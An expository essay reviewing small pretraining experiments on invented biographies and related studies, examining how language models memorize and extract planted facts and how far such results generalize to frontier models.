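# What small pretraining experiments on synthetic text show about frontier language models

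## Planted facts, extractability and external validity

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Fine-tuning comes later, takes far less time, and uses examples of a task, often questions paired with answers.

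To study what a model learns in pretraining and whether fine-tuning can bring it out, researchers often invent a body of text, such as biographies of people who never existed, pretrain a small model on it from scratch, and test the model. Since they wrote the text, they know everything the model could have learned from it. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) used 100,000 invented people and models that mostly had 124 or 302 million parameters. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, train on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, at a cost no university group can afford. The question is how much of what holds in the small experiments also holds for frontier models.

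Some experiments fall in between. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, most of them from the web, and altered only 1.8% of the text for their experiments. A planted fact, in either design, is an invented fact that researchers put into the training text so that they know everywhere it appears.

### Eliciting or teaching

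If a pretrained model gets a question right only after fine-tuning, the fine-tuning may have elicited an answer already in the model or taught it something new. The scores alone cannot separate the two cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent capability can look exactly like an absent one before training, and accuracy can rise in both cases.

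One way to distinguish eliciting a capability from creating one is by what the pretrained model could practically produce. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) counts an answer as reachable if the model could produce it within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Asking only whether the answer was possible would not help, because a language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero. Under this definition, fine-tuning elicits a capability when it makes reachable answers more frequent and creates one when it brings new answers within reach.

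Whether an answer seems present or absent depends on the number of attempts. An answer that turns up once in a thousand attempts will probably look absent to someone who asks ten times and present to someone who asks ten thousand times. A model can also get a fact right by luck. If it has learned a list of 200 cities, but nothing about where a certain person was born, it will still name the right city about once in 200 tries.

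Donoway and colleagues propose to measure how much fine-tuning puts into a model. Their quantity, excess description length, is

EDL = Σᵢ [ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − L_test(θ*)]

where the sum runs over the fine-tuning examples. The first term is the model's loss on the correct answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before training on that example. (The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, so it comes out in bits if the logarithm has base 2.) The second term is the average loss of the finished model on new examples. The total is the predictive information that training moved from the examples into the parameters. The hope is that eliciting and teaching leave different patterns as examples accumulate. The paper offers definitions, proofs and toy models, though, and it does not sort the facts in any actual large model into those that were there before and those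 that were not.

The two cases also overlap. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that learned to match medical terms to their identifiers. It learned pairs more accurately when it already weakly associated the term with the identifier, and it learned pairs with stronger associations sooner. The training was probably part teaching and part eliciting.

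A more basic difficulty with web-trained models, those pretrained mainly on large and varied collections of internet text, is telling where a correct answer came from. A model that correctly answers "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" may have extracted the answer from a biography of Lincoln, or it may have repeated it from training text that contained the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li reject the obvious remedy of deleting the question and training again, because similar questions would remain, some of them in French or broken English.

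In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such leftovers in the training data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish it. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, then had another language model judge whether the closest matches were rewordings of the test item. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set from the CodeForces programming contests. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

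Some of the matches may be spurious. A manual check found that the judging model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. With a hundred candidates per problem, these errors could add up, although a second model rechecked the accepted pairs. The problems are also programming tasks rather than facts. Still, when Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on rewordings of some items from MuSR, a reasoning test, at roughly the rate duplicates occur naturally, accuracy on the other items rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. This undermines the common safeguard of training on some test items and holding out the rest.

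Outsiders cannot run the search for most frontier models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with its tests.

The difference between eliciting and teaching matters when the supervisor is weaker than the model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker, GPT-2-level model, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and that of a GPT-4 fine-tuned on correct labels. A weak supervisor cannot teach what it does not know, so the hope is that it only needs to elicit what the strong model already knows. But the pretraining text included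 plenty of human work at the level the tests required, and Burns and colleagues warn that this "pretraining leakage" may have made elicitation artificially easy.

### Memorized and extractable facts

Planting facts avoids much of this, but it requires deciding what counts as a single fact. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, a later part of the same series, use a triple of name, attribute and value, such as (Anya Briar Forger, birth city, Princeton) for one of their invented people. They admit that defining a piece of human knowledge in general is hard, and that triples cover only a restricted domain. Plenty of ordinary trivia fits the form, such as the director of a film or the capital of a country, but an explanation of why a war began doesn't.

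Anya Briar Forger's biography in the training text gives her date of birth, followed by the words "spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." A pretrained model has memorized this fact if, given the biography up to the word "in", it continues with "Princeton, NJ". The fact is extractable if, after fine-tuning on questions about other facts, the model can also answer a question worded differently from the biography, such as "What is Anya Briar Forger's birth city?", without the biography in the prompt.

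The last condition matters most. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned the model on questions and answers about half of their invented people and tested it on the other half. If Anya is in the second half, fine-tuning can show the model what a question about a birth city looks like, but the fine-tuning data contains nothing about her. Her city was also drawn at random, so the model can't infer it from patterns among the other people. If the model does better than chance on people like Anya, the information must have come from their biographies in pretraining, and fine-tuning has elicited it. If the model can complete the biographies but fails the questions, the facts are memorized but not extractable, at least by that fine-tuning procedure.

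Nobody outside the developers can do this with a frontier model's own pretraining. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore define two similar notions by behavior alone. They take facts from Wikipedia and sample eight responses to each prompt. The grade of a prompt q is

g(q) = correct responses / (correct responses + incorrect responses).

A model counts as encoding a fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that give the original passage up to the missing name or date. It counts as knowing the fact if its grade exceeds 0.5 on all four questions asked without the passage. Two of the four run in reverse, giving the value and asking for the name.

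Encoding a fact is close to memorizing it. Knowing a fact is a stricter standard than extractability in one way, because the model must also answer reversed questions, but looser in another, because the researchers don't control what the model saw in training. A famous fact may have appeared there in thousands of wordings, including quiz questions, so the grades can show that a closed model retrieves the fact but not what in its training made that possible.

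### Internal and external validity

An experiment has internal validity to the degree that it justifies a causal conclusion about what happened within it. Small synthetic experiments tend to have high internal validity because researchers can pretrain two models that differ only in whether they get each biography in one wording or five. If the model given five wordings answers more questions, the wordings are the natural explanation. But if that model also got five times as many exposures (an exposure is one appearance of a fact during training, in any wording), researchers couldn't attribute the improvement to the wordings alone.

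External validity is the degree to which a causal relationship found in an experiment holds under other conditions. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002), a standard text on experiments in the social sciences, follows the psychologist Lee Cronbach in describing an experiment by its units, treatments, outcomes and settings. A result may hold when one of these changes but fail when another does. All four have counterparts in language-model research.

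The units are the models, which differ in size and architecture. The treatments are the features of the training text that the researchers vary, such as the number of wordings or the share of the text that carries facts. The outcomes are test scores. Allen-Zhu and Li counted an answer as correct only if it matched exactly, whereas Calderon and colleagues had a language model grade the responses. The settings correspond to training procedures: how many times the model is trained on the text, whether questions are included during pretraining or only afterwards, and which parameters fine-tuning may change. This match is the loosest of the four, since a setting in the social sciences is usually a place such as a school or a hospital.

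Applying a result from a small model trained on invented biographies to a frontier model means generalizing from one particular case to another, rather than from a random sample to its population. Shadish and colleagues give the example of a preschool program for poor Black children in Memphis, and ask whether a similar program would work for poor Hispanic children in Dallas. To answer, one has to argue that the differences don't matter or test the program there. Generalizing to a frontier model is harder still because the units, treatments and settings all change at once, and often the outcomes do too. If the result disappears, we can't tell which change was responsible. Experiments that change one or two things at a time are therefore useful, even when the models they study are still far from the frontier.

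### Four kinds of claim

The conditions for a result to carry over to frontier models depend on what the result claims. The same experiment can support both a modest claim and a very bold one, and readers easily move from one to the other without noticing.

The modest claim is that something can happen, for example that a model can memorize a fact that cannot then be extracted. One clear case establishes this, and a larger model without the effect does not refute it. Shadish and colleagues observe that social scientists sometimes run experiments only to show that an effect is possible and to understand its mechanism, without expecting it to occur widely. For the claim to matter for frontier models, however, someone must either show the effect in a comparable model or give good reason to think that the conditions behind it occur in frontier models.

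Other claims are about direction, meaning whether a factor raises or lowers a result. For example, augmentation, or presenting the same fact in several wordings or sentence orders during pretraining, might make facts easier to extract. This claim can hold even if the size of the effect varies greatly between models, as long as the sign stays the same. Shadish and colleagues think the conditions that reverse the sign usually matter most to policymakers, and probably to theorists too. Evidence for a directional claim should therefore come from tests under deliberately different conditions, including those where a reversal seems likely. A reversal occurred even in the biography experiment, where shuffling the sentences once without adding new wordings made extraction harder.

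A claim about a value depends more on experimental conditions than a claim about a direction does. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) put the capacity of a language model at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. In their experiments, that figure required about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and with 100 exposures it fell to about 1 bit. Applying the figure to a frontier model requires either a measurement under that model's conditions or a formula for how capacity changes with the conditions, tested over a wide enough range to justify extrapolation. Showing that frontier models also store more when they have more parameters does not help much, because it confirms only the direction of the effect.

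The boldest claim, from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), is that without augmentation, extraction is nearly impossible however one fine-tunes the model. No number of failed attempts can prove this, but failures are evidence for it, especially when the attempts differ from one another. Shadish and colleagues describe how defenders of a treatment answer each negative result with a new condition under which the treatment might have worked, until the untested conditions are so narrow that success under them would hardly matter. A claim about all fine-tuning methods needs a similar series of failed attempts, with different models, more data and procedures that the original researchers did not think of.

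A single success would in principle refute the claim, but only if it meets the claim's conditions, which is hard to verify in models trained on web text. If such a model answers a question about an obscure fact, its training text may have contained the fact in a second wording, or the question itself. Either would explain the answer without contradicting the claim. A convincing counterexample therefore requires a record of every time the fact appeared in training.

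## The invented-biography experiment and its extraction failure

The claim that extraction is nearly impossible without augmentation comes from one series of experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li, but their results support a narrower claim.

### How the experiment works

Each of the 100,000 invented people has a unique name and six attributes: date of birth, city of birth, university, major, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the first five independently and with equal probabilities from lists that included 200 American cities, 300 universities and 263 employers. The place of work is the city of the employer's headquarters, so everyone at Meta works in Menlo Park.

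Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and averages 73 tokens. A program picked one of about 50 templates for each sentence. In the basic version, each person has one biography, their name appears only at the beginning, and the attributes always come in the same order, with the date of birth first.

Templates produce stilted text, so Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, a language model from Meta, write a short biography of each person from the same attributes. Llama varied their order and added details, for example that Anya Briar Forger loves traveling. If a biography left out an attribute, they had Llama write a new one.

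They then pretrained models with a slightly modernized GPT-2 architecture on only these biographies. They used 124 million parameters for the template biographies and 302 million for the Llama-written ones. They also trained a model with 682 million parameters to check whether the smaller models failed because they were too small. The smallest model trained on about 3.9 billion tokens, which amounts to about 540 passes through the 7.3 million or so tokens of template biographies. The 302-million-parameter model made about 1,000 passes and the largest about 1,350.

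Fine-tuning used questions about half of the people, six per person. Some runs updated all the parameters, using six combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Others used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained parameters and trains small matrices added to them, with 25 combinations of matrix sizes.

### Memorized but not extracted

By the end of pretraining, the models had memorized the biographies. Given a biography up to an attribute, they predicted the attribute's first token correctly more than 99% of the time. After full fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they also answered almost every question about that half. But the model pretrained on single template biographies answered only 9.7% of questions about the other half correctly. The largest model, with almost 7,000 parameters per person, did no better with any of the fine-tuning settings tested. With Llama-written biographies,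 the score was 10.0%.

Changing the pretraining text made an enormous difference. The table gives the scores of the 124-million-parameter model on held-out people, with template biographies.

| Pretraining text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography per person, fixed order | 9.7% |
| One biography per person, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings per person, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording per person, in five different orders | 70% |
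| Five wordings per person, each shuffled | 96.6% |
| One biography per person, fixed order, with questions mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |

The number of training steps stayed the same, so the model with five biographies per person was trained on each person's facts about as often as the model with one, and extra exposure cannot explain its advantage. New wordings and new orders each helped, but reaching 96.6% took both. The position of the attributes probably explains the low score for biographies shuffled only once. In the fixed order, the date of birth always comes right after the name, but after shuffling, any given attribute comes right after the name for only about one person in six.

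The last row of the table comes from a different procedure, which Allen-Zhu and Li call mixed training. From the start of pretraining, the model was trained on everyone's biography together with questions about half of the people. It was then tested on the other half, who each still had only one biography in one wording. It answered 86.6% of the questions about them correctly, and 77.7% when Llama had written the biographies. One wording was enough as long as the model was trained on questions about other people while it was still learning the biographies.

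Allen-Zhu and Li's learning curves show that the model first learned facts about the people in the questions, mostly from the questions themselves rather than the biographies. It later connected those facts with the biographies and began to answer questions about everyone else. They compare this to studying for a test from past exam papers, and in the next part of the series they call the procedure less practical than fine-tuning afterwards. Questions supplied 80% of the training tokens, whereas the original Llama took 2% of its tokens from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Lower shares of questions gave lower scores, so 86.6% is not a good guide to what a small share of questions would do.

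### Why birth dates were easier

The 9.7% is an average over six attributes, and the model did much better on date of birth than on the rest. It gave the correct date for 33% of held-out people. Luck can't explain that, because there are 67,200 possible dates and an answer had to match in day, month and year. The other five attributes therefore averaged about 5%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 3%, mainly because so many of the employers have their headquarters in New York.

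Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that the date of birth always comes first. When the model learns to predict Anya's date of birth, only her name identifies her. By the time it reaches her employer, her date of birth, birth city, university and major identify her just as well as her name does. If the model learns to predict Meta from all of the preceding text, its loss is as low as if it had linked Meta to her name, but it can't answer a question that contains only her name.

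If this explanation is right, a fact should become harder to extract when it appears later in the text. Saito, Sohn and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the answer?*, moved the birthday sentence to later positions in invented biographies and fine-tuned Llama-2 on them, and accuracy on birthdays dropped. But position cannot fully explain the failure, because in the original experiment every date of birth came right after the name and the model still missed two thirds of them.

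### Evidence from inside the model

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the explanation more directly with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations while almost all of the model's weights stay fixed. If a probe can read Anya's employer from the activations at some point in the text, the model already encodes the employer in an easily usable form by that point.

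The researchers probed the models just before each of the six attributes in a biography. In the model trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was about 2% accurate, roughly the level of guessing, until the position immediately before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly just before the first one, when the model had seen little more than the name. Other probes received only the name, and their accuracy closely tracked the share of questions each model could answer after fine-tuning.

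The jump from 2% to nearly 100% does not quite show that the model used the earlier attributes to predict the employer. The model might compute the employer only when it has to, perhaps triggered by the phrase just before it, such as "She had a professional role at". Allen-Zhu and Li have better evidence for dependence on other attributes from a variant in which the order of three pairs varied but the order within each pair was fixed: date of birth before birth city, university before major, and employer before place of work. Probes predicted the second attribute of a pair much more accurately once the first had appeared.

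In a later experiment, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, trained existing models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters on 10,000 invented biographies, with the questions either mixed in or saved for a second stage. They compared how accurately a probe could predict a person's job from all the preceding text and from only the name and the phrase that introduces the job, with the earlier attributes removed. For the Llama model trained in two stages, the probe was 48% as accurate on the short input as on the full text. With mixed training, it was 82% as accurate. The two-stage model therefore seems to rely much more on the earlier attributes, which the questions do not contain.

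The problem also occurs in models that use the text on both sides of a word. Allen-Zhu and Li trained one to fill in hidden words, as the older language model BERT does. It could answer questions about dates and majors but did poorly on most other attributes, even with augmented biographies. If "Bellevue" is hidden in "Bellevue, WA", the model learns to guess it from the state, which is a stronger clue than a name several words away.

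### Celebrities help the others

The results above come from training text in which either everyone's biography is augmented or nobody's is. On the web, some people are described in thousands of ways and others only once. Allen-Zhu and Li imitated this by adding a second group of 100,000 "celebrities", each with five biographies that differed in wording and order. The original 100,000 people kept one biography each, with shuffled sentences. After pretraining a model on both groups, they fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities and tested it on questions about the original group.

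Accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Probes also detected these people's attributes earlier in the text, soon after the name. The celebrities' varied biographies plausibly taught the model to connect attributes with names in general, including the names of people with only one biography.

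Describing a minority of people in several ways can make the facts about everyone else extractable, which is perhaps the experiment's most important result for frontier models. Their training text describes an enormous number of people and things in many different ways, so a fact that appears in only one wording on the web may be extractable too. The experiment therefore gives a reason to expect that web-trained models won't behave like models trained on one biography per person.

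However, the celebrities' biographies helped less when their format differed from that of the others. The gain was smaller when the celebrities' biographies had shuffled sentences and the others kept a fixed order, and when only one group's biographies repeated the full name in every sentence. In a control run, half of the training text came from Wikipedia and a collection of books instead of celebrity biographies. The model's English improved, but it still struggled to answer questions about the invented people.

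A single control of this size is too little evidence to conclude that ordinary text does not improve extraction.

Unlike the celebrity biographies, the Wikipedia text in that run usually had one article per person rather than five, and it looked little like the invented biographies. A web-scale collection contains many more descriptions of the same people, in a much wider range of forms.

### Artificial features and the direction of their bias

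The invented biographies differ from real training text in several respects, and these don't all push the result the same way.

Real people's attributes are neither uniform nor independent. A name is a clue to where a person comes from, and a university to where they live. A web-trained model can use such patterns to guess, so it would score higher on real people even if it extracted facts no better. Drawing attributes at random removes this advantage and makes the failure look worse than it would in a test on real facts. But independence may also make facts easier to extract, because correlations can lead the model to connect attributes with each other instead of with the name. The place of work, the only attribute that depended on another, was the hardest of the six to extract from the template biographies.

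Every pretraining document is also a short biography with the same six attributes. This probably exaggerates the failure, since real facts turn up in news stories, lists and conversations as well. The fixed order adds to the problem, but the failure doesn't depend on it, because the model still scored only 10.0% with the Llama-written biographies, which varied the order.

The biography experiment may also exaggerate the benefit of rewording, because each fact fits in one short sentence and the new versions come from the same pool of templates. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 models further on more complicated material, namely research papers, court opinions and medical case reports. Paraphrases helped only when the batches (the text processed between parameter updates) were small. With the number of tokens held fixed, replacing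 some of the paraphrases with blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages about the same content helped more. The batches in the biography experiment held about 49,000 tokens, far fewer than in large pretraining runs, so rewording alone may help less in those runs.

The effect of repetition is harder to judge. Few passages on the web appear 540 times in a training run, let alone 1,350 times. That much repetition might tie the facts to their exact wording so firmly that fine-tuning can't separate them, which would exaggerate the failure. Each version appeared only about 108 times when the model saw five biographies per person, because the length of training stayed the same, and also in mixed training, where biographies made up a fifth of the tokens. Both successful procedures therefore reduced identical repetition as well as adding variety. Repetition can't explain the whole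 result, since five wordings in a fixed order scored 41% and five shuffled wordings scored 96.6% with the same number of repetitions. But a run with one biography per person and only 108 passes would have separated the effects of repetition and variety more cleanly.

Other evidence suggests that repetition can help. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had web-trained models memorize invented facts in one rigid form: a name, a meaningless symbol and the answer. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary questions about half of the facts. For facts about authors, accuracy on new question wordings was 35% after three memorization passes and 98% after 20. Twenty is far fewer than 540, so both findings could be right. A rare fact may also appear on the web too few times for a model to memorize it, in which case the problem is storage rather than extraction.

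Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch on the biographies and introduced questions only during fine-tuning. A web-trained model already associates "Where was she born?" with "She spent her early years in", which should make extraction easier, so training from scratch probably exaggerates the failure. The effect may be modest, however, because the name-only probes also failed, and they didn't require the model to understand a question. Zhang and colleagues used models that already had language ability from their original pretraining, and mixed training still beat two-stage training by more than 38 percentage points.

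Exact-match scoring can only lower the measured accuracy. "Princeton" counts as wrong if the correct answer is "Princeton, NJ", and so does a date with the right year but the wrong day. This makes the failure look somewhat worse, but it can't explain the gap between 9.7% and 96.6%, because the same rule applied to both models.

### From failed attempts to impossibility

Allen-Zhu and Li state their negative result most strongly in the abstract, where they write that unaugmented knowledge may lead to "0% accuracy, regardless of subsequent instruction fine-tuning". Elsewhere they call extraction nearly impossible. More recently, Allen-Zhu has written only that learning knowledge without rephrasing "can be far less efficient".

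Their results best support the mildest wording of the claim. Small models pretrained on only one biography per person could barely answer questions about five of the six attributes, under every fine-tuning setting they tried. They report similar results in later work with models of up to a billion parameters and 20 million people. This finding is solid, but the model did extract a third of the birth dates without augmentation, and the celebrity experiment produced 86.8% accuracy for people who had only one biography each. A model can therefore sometimes extract a fact that was not itself augmented. Extraction also depended on where the fact appeared in the text and what else the model had learned.

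The fine-tuning attempts differed in which parameters they changed and by how much, but they all used training examples in which a short answer directly followed a question. Fine-tuning could instead teach the model to write out a person's biography before answering. Since the model has memorized the biographies, it could probably start from Anya's name and reproduce her date of birth, then her birth city, Princeton, as it learned to do in pretraining. By Li and Liu's definition, her birth city would then count as reachable, even though the model can't give it directly.

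Models can also succeed when they answer directly. In Wu and colleagues' main experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters memorized 100 facts for each of five relations, such as who someone's mother is, with each fact appearing in only one form. After one pass of fine-tuning on half of the facts, with one question wording per relation, it correctly answered 76% of questions about the other half, up from 36% before fine-tuning. Seven other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, also improved substantially. These results contradict a general claim that facts seen in only one form can't be extracted, but they fit the proposed mechanism well, because the answer came right after the name and a symbol, with no other attributes in between.

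*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument that the failure occurs only under some conditions. For a very simple model that learns facts in various wordings and then trains on questions, it proves, under certain assumptions, that fine-tuning on some facts makes others extractable if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of the wordings used in pretraining. Success is more likely with more wordings per fact and more fine-tuning examples, and less likely with a larger pool of possible wordings.

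Xu and Chen's condition was probably met in the biography experiment. With about 50 templates per attribute and questions about 50,000 people, fine-tuning should have covered every wording many times. The failure more likely came from the surrounding attributes, because a model can learn to predict one attribute from another. Xu and Chen's analysis excludes this shortcut, since each of its sentences contains only one fact. It is therefore important to know how often real text offers a model the same shortcut.

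## Testing the extraction failure in web-trained models

Real text often allows that shortcut, since most articles state several facts about their subject. But web text also describes the same things in many ways and contains plenty of questions with answers, and both of these made facts extractable in the biography experiment. To find out which influence is stronger, researchers have taken web-trained models, trained them further on new documents, and asked them about the contents. They have also measured how much frontier models can recall from their ordinary training.

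### New film articles for Llama-2

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They took two sizes of Llama-2, which Meta had released in 2023, and continued their pretraining, meaning further next-token training on added documents. The documents were the opening sections of Wikipedia articles in the category for 2023, and a language model wrote roughly five questions for each. The test covered 256 films, and another 1,720 film articles came with training questions, as did the people in the first half of the biography experiment.

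In the standard procedure, the smaller version of the model trained on all the film articles ten times, and the larger version five times. Each then trained once on the questions about the 1,720 other films. The table gives the share of questions about the test films that each version answered with an exact match.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
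| Articles about the test films | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| Articles about all films, then questions about the other films | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| All of these articles and questions mixed together | 39.4% | 57.1% |
| Questions and articles about the other films mixed, then articles about the test films | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| Questions about the other films, then the same mixture, then articles about the test films | 48.1% | not reported |
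| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

Jiang and colleagues recommend training on questions before the new documents. The gains they emphasize come from different versions of this method. The smaller model gained 17.8 percentage points, reaching 48.1%, with the three-stage version, and the larger gained 16.3 points, reaching 62.7%, with the two-stage version. With the two-stage version, the smaller model gained 15.1 points.

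The scores look low partly because film questions are hard to answer with an exact match. One answer is "His studies, direction of the Manhattan Project, and 1954 security hearing", which a model will rarely reproduce word for word. Even with the article in the prompt, the larger model matched only 78.2% of the answers. Its score of 46.4% after the standard procedure is about three fifths of that.

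That is far from the near-total failure in the biography experiment, and Jiang and colleagues present it as a different result. But Allen-Zhu and Li cite the same work as confirming that their findings apply to a pretrained Llama model. Both readings have some basis. Llama-2 could answer questions about documents it had only just trained on, but the fine-tuning at the end added just 2.7 points for the smaller model and 4.7 for the larger. By then the smaller model had memorized the articles almost perfectly, but it still answered most questions wrong.

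As in the biography experiment, questions helped more when they came earlier, but the effect was much smaller. Mixing everything together raised the smaller web-trained model's score by 9 points over the standard procedure, compared with 77 points in the biography experiment.

After several passes through plain articles, the models had trouble sticking to the question-and-answer format, so Jiang and colleagues added 64 questions with answers to the run on test-film articles alone. This complicates the comparison because it gives that run a very small amount of mixed training. The added questions probably can't explain a gain of 18 points, but Jiang and colleagues give no score without them.

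### Why Llama-2 did better

Jiang and colleagues suggest that Llama-2 had already learned to extract knowledge because its pretraining text contained both ordinary documents and questions with answers. This is plausible, but Llama-2 differed from the biography models in other ways.

One difference is that Llama-2 was much larger. The smaller version had ten times as many parameters as the largest biography model, and it had to learn only about 2,000 short articles. That is more than 3 million parameters per article, compared with fewer than 7,000 per invented person, although Llama-2's parameters also stored everything else it had learned. The 70-billion-parameter version did better than the smaller one throughout, as we would expect if size matters, but it also knew more about the films at the start and trained on the articles half as many times.

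Some of the answers may also have been in Llama-2's original training data. The low scores before training on the new articles suggest that most were not, but Jiang and colleagues admit that a film released in 2023 may have been written about earlier. A wrong answer also doesn't prove that a fact was absent. Llama-2 might have stored a director's name too weakly to produce it, and the new article might have strengthened a memory already formed from several wordings.

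Jiang and colleagues' best evidence on overlap comes from a smaller test, in which they trained the 7-billion-parameter model on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies. The model answered 2.9% of the questions before training, about what guessing would give, and 29.6% afterwards. No earlier text could have mentioned these people, so overlap can't be the whole explanation. The 29.6% is also well above the 9.7% that the original model reached after fine-tuning. But Jiang and colleagues don't report whether each person had more than one biography. If they did, augmentation could account for some of the difference.

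The same test supports their own explanation. Training the model first on questions and articles about other subjects from 2023 raised its score on the invented people from 29.6% to 58.1%, so practice with questions about unrelated topics made new facts easier to extract. Questions without their articles helped much less in the film test, adding 1 point for the smaller model and 8 for the larger. The benefit seems to come from seeing the same fact both as a statement and as an answer, which happens often on the web. These results show that additional practice helps Llama-2, but not whether the practice it got in its original pretraining explains its head start.

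The celebrity result from the biography experiment suggests another explanation, which doesn't require the pretraining data to include questions. Llama-2 had presumably trained on varied descriptions of thousands of films and may have learned to connect a film's details with its title.

These results don't separate the effects of size, practice with questions and varied descriptions, because the same pretrained model combined all three. Researchers can't remove the questions from Llama-2's training after the fact, so they would have to pretrain new models. For example, they could pretrain models of the same size on web text with and without questions, then train each on the same new documents.

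Zhang and colleagues tested models that had already trained on the web and found that web pretraining does not make the problem disappear. Each invented person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, and even the cities and employers were fictitious. The models correctly completed at least 88.7% of the biographical facts and answered at least 98.1% of the questions they had trained on. Yet, as described above, they did far worse on questions about the held-out people when they trained on the biographies first and the questions afterward.

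The original models were trained on each biography at least 540 times. Zhang and colleagues' models were trained on each one only about 16 to 45 times before the questions, assuming each batch held 32 biographies, as the reported batch size suggests. The gap between two-stage and mixed training remained, so it doesn't require hundreds of identical repetitions.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model's internal state just before giving a person's job in the biography with that just before answering a question about the job. The model usually answered correctly if the similarity was above a certain threshold and failed if it was below. In the Llama model, the similarity was above the threshold for 76% of people after mixed training, but only 20% after the standard two-stage training. So two-stage training probably made only about a fifth of the jobs extractable. That would be better than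 the original model's roughly 5% for attributes other than date of birth, but still a severe failure.

These facts came late in the models' training, in a concentrated block, whereas most facts in a frontier model's training data are scattered among trillions of other tokens. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't cover knowledge from the original pretraining.

### Fine-tuning on famous or obscure facts

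When fine-tuning fails to bring out a fact, the choice of fine-tuning examples may be part of the cause. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) studied this effect in an artificial language and then looked for it in web-trained models.

In the artificial language, a fact consists of three tokens: a subject, a relation and an answer. A few subjects appear very often in pretraining and most appear rarely, as on the web. Fine-tuning replaces the relation with a new token that stands for a question, and the model has to learn that the two mean the same thing. All the facts appeared in pretraining, and the model could complete them in their original form. Even so, fine-tuning on the most frequent subjects gave about 10% better accuracy on other facts than fine-tuning on the least frequent ones.

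Ghosal and colleagues explain this with a transformer that has a single layer. They define how firmly the model stores a fact, which they call its salience, as

S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

where s is the subject, r the relation and a the answer. The function φ turns a token into a vector, and the matrix W_V, learned in pretraining, determines how strongly each input token points to each possible answer. Salience is thus the strength with which the subject alone points to the right answer. The model combines this with what the question token suggests, in proportion to the attention it gives to each. In their construction, the model answers incorrectly once its attention to the subject falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant. A fact with high salience can survive on little attention to the subject, but a fact with low salience can't.

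Fine-tuning changes how much attention the model gives to the name in a question. For example, one training question might be about the occupation of an obscure actor. The model has only a weak link from the name to "actor", but the word "occupation" alone makes "actor" a likely answer. Training on this question therefore shifts attention from the name to the word "occupation", including in questions about other people. After many such examples, the model answers with common occupations even for people whose occupations it has stored.

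Ghosal and colleagues looked for this failure in models with 7 billion parameters, using questions about countries, sports and occupations from a dataset called PopQA. For fine-tuning, they kept only questions whose answers were the USA, soccer or actor, and split them into a half about famous subjects and a half about obscure ones, so that both halves taught the same three answers. They tested the models only on questions with other answers.

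Accuracy was 20.1% with prompting alone, 44.5% after fine-tuning on famous subjects and 37.4% after fine-tuning on obscure ones. The two fine-tuned models scored about the same on the most popular fifth of the test questions but differed on less popular ones. As predicted, the Llama model fine-tuned on obscure subjects also attended less to the names in the questions.

The fine-tuning examples contained none of the test answers, so fine-tuning must have elicited answers the model had learned in pretraining, perhaps partly just by teaching it to answer in the expected form. But some of the test questions may have been on the web, so the improvement doesn't show that the model extracted the answers from ordinary documents.

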